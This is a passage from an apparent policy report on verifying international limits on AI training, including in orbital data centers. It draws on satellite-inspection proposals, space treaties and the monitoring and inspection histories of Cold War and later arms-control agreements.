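Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and solar panels turn perhaps 20% to 30% of it into electricity. If images showed 400 square meters of panels, the satellite could generate between 109 and 163 kilowatts. That would run 85 to 128 H100s in ordinary Nvidia servers, if nothing else on board needed power. At the rate in the earlier examples, those chips would take between seven and eleven months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in the strictest proposed ban. As with a building, the observer would also need to know, or guess, which chips were inside.

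An observer can also estimate a satellite's power use from the area of its radiators. Forethought's figure of 633 watts per square meter applies to a panel at 20°C. The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the same panel at 40°C would shed about 824 watts per square meter. An observer who measured the area but not the temperature could be wrong by almost a third, which is still a smaller error than in many of the estimates for buildings.

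Forethought calculated its figures to assess whether orbital data centers were feasible, not to monitor them, and nobody can yet check such an estimate against a large data center in orbit. Large panels also don't prove that a satellite is a data center, since a powerful radar needs them too. A cooler radiator might suggest that the chips were idle, but a radiator's temperature, like the fans on a building, would not show whether busy chips were training.

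### PAXSAT, a Canadian design for satellites that inspect satellites

In the 1980s, Canada studied whether countries other than the superpowers could observe satellites in orbit to verify a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union verified most arms agreements with their own secret satellites and often accused each other of violations. No third party could check the accusations. France had proposed an international satellite agency in 1978 but later lost enthusiasm. Canada's foreign ministry then commissioned a more modest study, which includes Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985).

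The study examined whether satellites under international control could verify arms treaties, and what equipment they would need. It described PAXSAT A, which would examine other satellites for weapons, and PAXSAT B, which would count tanks and other equipment on the ground in Europe. A small group of PAXSAT A satellites would carry cameras for visible and infrared light, multispectral sensors that compare several wavelengths, and radar. They would send their data to Earth, where analysts would try to work out each inspected satellite's function.

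The feasibility study concluded that countries outside the two superpowers had the necessary technology. Dorn (1987) wrote in *PAXSAT* that analysts could identify a satellite's type "with considerable certainty". Dorn represented the group Science for Peace at the United Nations and supported the project. Canada never built the satellites, so nobody tested this finding in orbit. There was also no treaty banning all weapons in space for PAXSAT A to verify.

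PAXSAT relied on the link between a satellite's form and its function. For example, a radar satellite needs an antenna, and a telescope needs an opening for light. Sensors like PAXSAT's could probably help distinguish an orbiting data center from a radar satellite or a telescope. They would be much less useful for verifying a limit on training, since switching from inference to training does not change a satellite's form.

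### The dispute over Cosmos 2553

Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022, has since provided a real test of how much outsiders can establish about a satellite. In February 2024, the United States alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 if Russia placed it in orbit. That May, Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, linked the program to an unnamed satellite in an unusual orbit. Breaking Defense's *Is Russia’s Cosmos 2553 satellite a test for a future orbital nuclear* (2024) confirmed that Stewart meant Cosmos 2553. No US official has said that the satellite itself carries a nuclear weapon.

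Russia's defense ministry said the satellite was testing new instruments under radiation and heavy charged particles, The Independent reported. Stewart answered that the radiation in that orbit was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described.

Commercial and independent observers learned a good deal about the satellite. It follows a circular orbit about 2,000 kilometers up, where the only known objects near it were 11 dead satellites. LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects by radar, found that the satellite was unusually dense and noticed in November 2024 that it had begun to tumble. Payload's *Out of Control Russian Satellite Highlights Counterspace Threat* reports that photographs by the satellite company Maxar confirmed the tumbling, and takes this as a sign that the satellite no longer worked. SatNews (2025), citing Reuters, adds that telescope data from another company, Slingshot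 Aerospace, also showed the satellite spinning.

Nearly all of this evidence fits more than one explanation. A remote orbit would be a relatively safe place to keep a nuclear weapon for years, but it also suits an Earth-observing radar satellite, which several independent experts think Cosmos 2553 mainly is. The density could come from a dummy warhead or from heavy shielding around ordinary electronics. Pavel Podvig, a UNIDIR researcher, guessed that the satellite carried a shielding experiment. He told Breaking Defense that US intelligence seemed to connect the equipment with a nuclear weapon, but that "it's nearly impossible to prove or disprove."

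Schneider and Süß (2025), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Space*, are more confident and call Russia's civilian explanation entirely implausible. They cite the radiation level and American press reports, based on government sources, of a dummy warhead on board. Yet they say that nobody could identify a nuclear payload from outside until it exploded. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on trust in the US government, which readers in Moscow or Beijing would not share.

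The United States probably has better evidence than the public has. Breaking Defense points out that two small American surveillance satellites had a chance to examine Cosmos 2553, and the Pentagon's tracking data are more precise than commercial data. Even so, according to press accounts that The Space Review collected, American agencies needed some time to work out that a Russian launch in 2022 had been practice for putting a nuclear weapon into orbit. Publishing the evidence could reveal how the agencies obtained it, so the dispute still rests on the two governments' conflicting claims.

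A nuclear warhead emits radiation that could reveal it to an inspector satellite, but AI chips emit no such radiation, whether or not they are training. *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (GCSP, 2026) reports on an expert meeting that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and two other organizations held in May 2026. Several participants thought that a satellite with a gamma-ray detector could recognize a warhead without the owner's help. It would have to fly close or wait a long time, because at ten times the distance only a hundredth of the radiation reaches the detector. Taking X-ray images would require two satellites in line with the suspect one, which is practical only if the owner cooperates. Approaching without permission could also provoke a confrontation.

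### Whether states can verify a ban on weapons in space

Governments were arguing about what satellites carry long before Cosmos 2553. In February 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty to ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. Their draft defined a space weapon as a device specially produced or converted to do harm. Both this draft and the revised one they presented in 2014 left verification to a possible later protocol.

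Three weeks after the first draft appeared, DeSutter (2008), the State Department's assistant secretary for verification, set out why the United States considered such bans unverifiable in *Is An Outer Space Arms Control Treaty Verifiable*. DeSutter began with the definition of a weapon. If a weapon is only something made to do harm, inspectors have to establish its maker's intent. If it is anything able to damage a satellite, the ban covers every object in space, since any of them could hit another.

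DeSutter then argued that a state could easily disguise a violation. Satellites normally maneuver, so the ability to steer toward another satellite does not prove a violation, and the owner could blame a collision on a malfunction. A satellite might also carry a hidden second payload. Even a very intrusive inspection before launch might miss it or fail to establish its purpose.

These objections to a weapons ban are serious, but verification was only part of the American position. DeSutter said the United States would oppose the proposed restrictions even if it could verify them, because they would constrain legitimate defense and commerce. Breaking Defense's *Despite conventional wisdom, space arms control verification possible* (2024) reported on a framework from Mick Gleason of the Aerospace Corporation, a research center that advises the US government. The framework is meant to stop governments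 from using verification as a "convenient excuse" for giving up on space arms control.

Others would restrict what satellites do rather than what they are. A Dutch government study published by the Netherlands Space Office finds that tracking can provide objective evidence of close approaches, irregular maneuvers and the creation of debris. For example, Azcárate Ortega and colleagues note that the US military learned almost instantly that India had destroyed a satellite in a test.

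The two sides agree more than they appear to about what verification has to achieve. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues want it to detect significant violations in time and to make cheating difficult and expensive. They do not expect it to catch every violation, or any single method to be enough. DeSutter likewise accepted that an agreement could be "effectively verifiable" with weak monitoring if the parties had good records of compliance and a violation would do little damage. The two sides disagree about how much undetected cheating a state can safely tolerate, which depends on the weapon and the rival as well as the sensors.

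Recent studies are cautiously positive. Participants at the Geneva meeting called verification of the nuclear ban difficult but increasingly feasible. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) surveys the world's sensors but finds clear technical hurdles, and concludes that any agreement will need both better technology and political progress. Political progress may be getting harder. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that other states would see the space-based part of Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense system, as a possible weapon against satellites, which could undermine UN talks on responsible behavior in space.

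A training limit would be harder to check from a distance than either kind of rule. An illegal training run creates no debris and requires no unusual maneuver. It also requires no forbidden object, because the same satellite can legally run inference. The problem is easier than DeSutter's in one respect, because the amount of computation is a physical fact that does not depend on anyone's intentions. But the instruments that could measure it would have to be on board the satellite.

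That makes inspection before launch more important. In 1988, the Soviet Union proposed an International Space Inspectorate to check before launch that space objects carried no weapons. UNIDIR still lists inspections of spacecraft and launch vehicles as an available tool, along with staff interviews and launch monitoring, but calls such visits the most intrusive part of any verification system. DeSutter doubted that any country would accept the most thorough inspections, given commercial or security concerns.

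A ban on orbital data centers would be much easier to check than a limit on training, because outsiders can see launches and large solar panels. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* calls for a moratorium on large-scale data infrastructure in orbit until countries agree on inclusive rules, though it does not discuss verification. Its author fears that a few companies will fill the most useful orbits.

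### What the space treaties require

The Outer Space Treaty and the 1975 Registration Convention already require states to supervise satellites and disclose certain facts about them. Neither was written with AI in mind, but several provisions are broad enough to cover a data center in orbit.

| Provision | What it requires | What it offers someone checking a training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | A state answers for its national activities in space, including those of companies, which need its authorization and continuing supervision | A government has to supervise the operator, but not to share what it learns |
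| Article VIII | The state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it | That state can regulate the satellite, and others have no right to inspect it |
| Article IX | States consult if an activity might cause harmful interference with the space activities of others | Very little, because training a model does not obviously interfere with other satellites |
| Article X | States consider requests to observe the flight of objects they launch | A chance to compare tracking data, if the launching state agrees |
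| Article XI | States report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities as far as is feasible and practicable | A possible basis for reports on computing, but each state decides what is feasible |
| Article XII | Installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies are open to visitors from other parties, with reciprocity and advance notice | No right to visit a satellite orbiting the Earth |
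| Registration Convention, Article IV | The state of registry gives the UN basic facts about each object | The existence, orbit and general function of the satellite |

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty shows that states have accepted inspections in space in principle. But it covers only facilities on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it would not give foreign visitors access to an AI chip in a satellite 500 kilometers above the Earth.

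Under the Registration Convention, a state must report five things about a satellite: the launching state or states; a designator or registration number; the date and place of launch; the basic orbit, meaning its period, tilt relative to the equator, and highest and lowest points; and the satellite's general function. The only deadline is "as soon as practicable". Radars can measure the orbit anyway, so a verifier would learn most from the general function, but a state could report that with a phrase such as "data processing". The convention does not require states to report a satellite's chips, power or use.

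Proposals to expand these disclosures have mostly concerned safety and traffic. A UN resolution of 2007 and a group of government experts in 2013 recommended reporting more facts, such as changes in a satellite's status and its expected date of re-entry. Participants at the Geneva meeting complained that states had not carried out transparency recommendations they had agreed to. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, urges operators of orbital data centers to publish the number of their satellites, their orbits, how they maneuver and which ground stations they depend on. Knowing the ground stations could help a verifier find the people who control the computing. The list does not include the computing power on board or what the operator uses it for.

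### Whether orbit is a legal vacuum

Some writers think these treaties leave data centers in orbit almost without law. In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary in JURIST, Vishal Sharma calls them "Legal Ghost Ships", out of reach of any democratic audit or subpoena. Sharma argues that a court on Earth cannot seize an orbital server, no regulator can board one, and the state supervising a satellite has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy law.

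LaRivee and Petit, of the Atlantic Council, see a narrower gap. They accept that governments are responsible for the satellites that they or their companies launch, but say that no legal framework settles who owns data in orbit or how companies may use and transfer it.

A company that operates satellites remains largely within reach of its own government. It still has offices, bank accounts, staff and ground stations on Earth, and the government can order it to hand over records or take away its license. Forethought observes that in the United States, deployment in orbit goes through a few federal agencies, while a data center on the ground needs approval from many local ones. The federal government could use its approval process as a convenient point of control. The license for Starmind shows that the government can attach conditions, although the published ones do not cover computing.

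Forethought warns that AI developers could exploit legal ambiguities. Sharma writes that a satellite stays under the supervision of its launching state, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty assigns that duty to "the appropriate State Party". If a company from one country launches a satellite from another and sells computing to customers in a third, the governments may disagree about which of them must supervise it.

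Sharma's description is mostly accurate for a foreign government. The treaties give it a state to complain to and hold responsible, but no way to demand the operator's records or examine the chips. If the United States suspected a Chinese satellite of illegal training, it would have to take the matter to the Chinese government, and China would have to do the same with an American satellite. An agreement limiting training would need to include its own rights of access, through inspections before launch or instruments on board.

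None of these writers on space law or verification discusses a limit on AI training. The verification studies are about weapons, and Sharma, LaRivee and Petit write mainly about data. The closest proposal is Sharma's, that international law should require cryptographically secured "observer algorithms" in the hardware of orbital data centers to prove in real time that the operator is obeying privacy law. A version for training limits would amount to an on-chip meter or a guarantee processor, and Sharma does not explain how to build one.

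## Treaties checked from a distance

For a quarter of a century, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without letting inspectors onto each other's bases. Until the INF Treaty of 1987, according to Harack and colleagues, they checked these agreements with their own satellites, radars and other instruments, known as national technical means. These worked well when a treaty restricted something outsiders could see or hear, but less well when the signal was faint or when outsiders could see an object but not its purpose.

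### Banning the tests that others could detect

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, but not underground. An explosion in the open air produces a bright flash and a pressure wave, and the wind carries its radioactive debris to other countries. An underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock and shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of about seven suspicious tremors a year, but the Soviet Union offered at most three inspections. The negotiators eventually banned only the tests they could detect from a distance.

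*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND report's lead author, finds no clear violation of this or any later test ban. But the treaty left a large gap, and the nuclear powers went on developing weapons through underground tests, as Hall points out in *30 years later* (2026).

At least one case remains unresolved. In September 1979, an American satellite built to watch for nuclear tests recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, of the kind a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere makes. A White House panel of scientists thought the flash probably had another cause, but many intelligence analysts disagreed.

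### SALT I and the promise not to hide

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles. The other, a five-year interim agreement, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines.

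Most land-based launchers were silos, concrete-lined shafts with heavy doors. Digging one takes months and leaves marks that a satellite can photograph. Satellites could not count spare missiles in storage or the warheads on each missile, and the agreement limited neither. Both countries then put more warheads on their missiles, so the number of weapons rose while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

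In both agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification. Baker's examples of what such promises forbid are jamming a satellite and putting nets over mobile missiles.

These promises made it a violation to cover a site, and a large cover is easy to photograph. Otherwise, a state could legally have covered up new silos, and a photograph showing none would have meant little. By making the promises, both governments also accepted being watched from space. Such promises have since become routine. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START (2010), recalled that non-interference was among the easiest points to agree on.

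The ban on concealment did not, however, require either side to change its usual practices for construction, assembly or repair, so work that had always been done indoors could stay out of sight.

The ABM Treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could privately ask each other about what they saw in satellite images. In 1973, American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. Soviet officials explained that they were protected control posts, and the United States eventually accepted this. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over silos during construction work, and the United States later made them smaller. Satellite images prompted both disputes, but the governments had to talk to resolve them.

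### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors toward incoming warheads as part of a nationwide defense, which the treaty was meant to prevent. Such radars take years to build, so the other side would have plenty of warning if a country started building one in the wrong place.

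In July 1983, an American spy satellite first detected a ten-story radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Satellites had missed the first several years of construction, but they found the radar about four years before analysts expected it to start working, in 1987.

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but its position and direction suggested it was for early warning. It faced northeast across Soviet territory. The Christian Science Monitor's article *Krasnoyarsk radar* described this as ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites.

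The governments discussed the radar in the consultative commission in 1983 but did not settle the matter. In January 1984 the White House published a study accusing the Soviet Union of five treaty violations and four probable violations. Kaplan wrote in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (1985) that the radar was the most serious. Soviet officials responded by complaining about American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England.

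Some of them privately knew the accusation was correct. In a December 1986 note, Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The following April, a defense magazine published a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to support the American claim, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. Later that year, the Soviet Union let American visitors tour the site.

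In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The Soviet Union stopped construction that October. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation", according to the newspaper's *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

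The Soviet government admitted the violation six years after the Americans discovered the radar. The Americans had photographed the building, and the treaty's rule concerned its location and direction, both visible from above, but they could not force the Soviet government to agree about its purpose. The delay did less harm than it might have because the radar never went into service. In the example of 10,000 chips, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would finish in 29 days, leaving very little time for a similar argument.

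### Encrypted test data under SALT II

The SALT II treaty of 1979 restricted missiles as well as their launchers. Each side could introduce only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5% in certain measurements, including its launch weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the load it can deliver. For example, if an existing missile had a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, a version with 1,060 would count as a new type.

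Photographs cannot show a difference that small. Outsiders could estimate it from telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight for its engineers to study. A missile's thrust and acceleration, for example, give an estimate of its mass. The United States recorded Soviet broadcasts from listening posts, ships and aircraft, but could use them only if they were not encrypted.

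As a compromise, SALT II allowed each side to encrypt missile test data except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The two governments never agreed on when that was the case. The United States complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting too much, including data from tests of the SS-25 missile. The United States considered the SS-25 a second new type of missile, which the treaty forbade, while the Soviet Union called it an update of the older SS-13. Soviet negotiators asked which measurements the Americans needed, but the Americans refused to answer because a list would have shown how much their listening posts could pick up.

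The US Senate never approved SALT II, although both governments said they would respect its limits. President Reagan threatened in 1985 to stop respecting them and carried out the threat in 1986. The next major treaty on long-range weapons, START I (1991), replaced the compromise with a much stricter rule. Baker reports that it banned encrypting test data, jamming foreign receivers, broadcasting in a narrow beam and hiding the data in capsules dropped from the missile, but allowed 11 exceptions a year for encryption and capsules. The two sides also exchanged test data directly.

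The measurements reached American receivers without anyone entering a Soviet base, but they were useful only while the Soviet Union chose to leave them readable. A verifier who relied on signals from an orbital data center would similarly depend on the operator's choice to leave them readable.

### Judging the size of an underground test

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is an unusually close precedent for a limit on training because it also set a maximum amount. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Outsiders had to estimate the yield of each test from the strength of its seismic waves.

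As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in yield raises the seismic magnitude by about 0.75. An error in magnitude therefore becomes a much larger error in yield:

factor by which the yield is wrong = 10^(error in magnitude ÷ 0.75)

An error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 375. This was a problem in practice because the rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, which made Soviet tests look larger than American tests of the same yield. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought the apparent excess came from the rock.

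In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and the results supported the seismologists. The visits gave both sides a reference for interpreting seismic readings taken from abroad. MIRI hopes for a similar benefit from temporary access to data centers.

### A network for detecting nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Its International Monitoring System uses four kinds of sensor to pick up evidence of an explosion wherever it takes place.

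| Sensor | What it records | Planned stations |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 170 |
| Infrasound | Very low sounds in the air | 60 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sounds in the oceans | 11 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 |

Sixteen laboratories bring the planned total to 337 facilities, of which 307 were operating in February 2026. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). The CTBTO is the treaty's organization in Vienna.

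This is strong evidence that the network can detect tests of that size, but North Korea announced its tests and had little reason to disguise them. Seismic waves can suggest an explosion, but only radioactive material can prove that it was nuclear, and the stations found none after North Korea's 2009 test. Baker counts no known major failures for the network, though that count cannot include undiscovered violations.

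A state can make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in salt, and that the factor in hard rock would be 20 to 40. A 400-ton test in rock would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. At known test sites, seismologists can compare new signals with records of earlier explosions and may detect a test of only a few tons. But a nuclear test of that size is difficult to tell from a chemical explosion or a small earthquake.

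The treaty provides for short-notice inspections to resolve such doubts, but nobody can request one because the treaty is not in force. It has 188 signatures, and 179 states had ratified it by September 2026, according to Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). To enter into force, it needs ratification by all 44 states on a list, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network already operates provisionally, and the organization is practicing inspections. An exercise in Namibia in November 2026 involved about 250 experts, according to Коммерсантъ's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

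### The alleged Chinese test

In October 2025, President Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The announcement caused confusion because it could have meant nuclear explosions or only missile flights (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Trump also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both countries deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

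On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior U.S. State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had muffled such tests to hide them. Another official later said the test took place at the Lop Nur test site and had a magnitude of 2.75.

Floyd (2026) reported that the monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-ton level, but that these data alone could not show their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found the strong compression waves that an explosion produces. But natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

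Satellite images also did not settle whether the alleged test took place, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Floyd's first statement said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and China's ambassador in Vienna cited this as a refutation. But the statement does not refute the allegation, because the network cannot reliably identify an explosion that small.

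The United States may have other evidence of the alleged Chinese test, but a U.S. official declined to tell NPR whether it does (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). In September, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of muffled nuclear tests, and NNSA (2026) again stated as fact that the Chinese test took place. In October, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed the Chinese test.

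Even a global network needs some cooperation from the states it monitors, because many of its stations are on their territory. The State Department reported in 2020 that China had blocked access to data from its stations, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. More recently, the United States has been pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

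### Outward signs of training

These treaties worked best when the forbidden act had a sign that permitted activities rarely produced.

| Restricted act or object | What outsiders can detect | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the atmosphere | Flash, pressure wave and radioactive debris | Very little, if there is debris |
| Missile silo | Digging, concrete and a heavy door | Occasionally another kind of bunker |
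| Early-warning radar in the interior | Location and direction of the antenna | A radar for tracking satellites |
| Underground nuclear test | Seismic waves and sometimes radioactive gas | Earthquakes and chemical explosions, especially small ones |
| Training run above a limit | The data center, its cooling and its power supply | Inference on the same chips |

Harack and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the same chips can do many kinds of work. Outsiders may eventually see a new product or weapon, but not most of the development behind it. The researchers conclude that distant observation can support an agreement on AI but cannot replace cooperation.

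*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data center would find "no physical traces" separating permitted computations from prohibited ones. That claim is too strong, because the power rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues studied is a physical trace. But detecting it requires a meter at the site, so the comparison still holds for someone watching from abroad.

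A promise not to conceal would also help less than it did with missiles. Covering a silo or mobile launcher looked suspicious because these were normally outdoors, whereas data centers normally keep chips indoors and encrypt their traffic to protect their customers. An exception for usual practices, like the one in SALT I, would let operators continue doing both.

One objection to this pessimism is that the most advanced AI still needs a great deal of visible equipment. Harack and colleagues contrast it with cyber weapons, which someone might build with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. They estimate that training even a moderately important AI system costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The contrast is fair, but the equipment shows only that a state could train such a system, not that it is doing so. They allow for one exception. If developers could train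 the largest models only at a single site, a state that paid extra for one enormous data center would probably be planning a very large run. However, they expect training across several sites to work, so they do not rely on this sign.

Another objection is that negotiators created some of the signs that made missiles easy to check. According to Baker, START I required different types of missile to have features that made them easy to tell apart, and some treaties required states to open roofs so that satellites could see underneath. Without such measures, different missiles could look alike. The Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

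Some researchers want to make AI systems easier to tell apart too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Hickey that better technical means of distinguishing permitted from restricted systems would make future verification possible. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can run only inference or other selected tasks. With such chips, knowing what hardware a site had would reveal much more about what it could do. Someone would still have to check the chips before installation and make sure nobody replaced them.

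Baker is the most optimistic about the nuclear comparison. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of checking AI training would be no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, information at least as sensitive as the location of a data center. But Baker's proposal relies on functions built into the chips and on inspectors who visit to confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Baker is therefore optimistic about verification like that of the later nuclear treaties, which used inspectors as well as satellites.

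## Treaties that relied on inspectors, and those without any checks

Inspectors could count the warheads inside a missile and establish how often a state had separated plutonium, which satellites and seismometers could not do. But they could work only where governments let them in, and most of the agreements that gave them the best access have ended or broken down. The Biological Weapons Convention never provided for inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a powerful right of inspection that none of them has used.

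### Inspectors at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection. Each also wanted to know that the other was not building more. Satellites could not confirm this, because the permitted SS-25 left its factory at Votkinsk in a closed canister that could have held a banned SS-20.

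Monitors could check the factories without entering them. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk plant, and a Soviet team lived beside a plant in Utah. According to Baker, anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where monitors measured it and, when necessary, X-rayed it. Sensors or cameras covered the rest of the fence.

Monitoring at factory gates is a good precedent for checking a site from its boundary, but it depended on missiles being large. A trained model is a file, which its owner can send out over a cable or use without moving it. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would watch the cables much as inspectors watched the gates. The gate monitoring was also expensive, and New START's negotiators later dropped it, reportedly because they thought it had not been very useful.

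INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant to be based on land. Russia had also flown it shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a mobile, land-based missile with a forbidden range.

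Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometers. In January 2019, it showed foreign officers a launcher and canister, but American officials stayed away because observers cannot tell how far a missile can fly by looking at it on the ground. The United States left the treaty that August.

Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate. The first accusations came about five years after development of the 9M729 missile began and two years before Russia finished testing it. Five years later, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the intermediate-range force the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Inspectors might not have found the missile sooner, because they could visit only declared sites. The United States detected the violation from a distance but could not persuade Russia to end it.

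### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. To verify compliance, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then opened its front end, keeping the warheads under a soft cover that hid their design but allowed inspectors to count them. If a tenth of the missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of including at least one.

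The two governments also exchanged inventories twice a year and reported changes in between. The detail in these reports made cheating harder. Baker points out that if a state declares a number for every base, a visit to one base may be enough to prove a figure false, whereas disproving a national total requires knowing about many of the state's bases.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, although it promised to respect the limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. American confidence in Russia's compliance declined gradually. The State Department thought Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023, but might have exceeded it by a small number at times in 2024.

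New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, Коммерсантъ reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement including China. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

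The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps toward limits. For now, neither Russia nor the United States has a right to inspect the other's long-range weapons.

### Iraq and the building next door

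Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let it check the material. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb.

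Safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have worked well at declared sites. Baker finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these safeguards. Yet seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty, mostly at undeclared sites.

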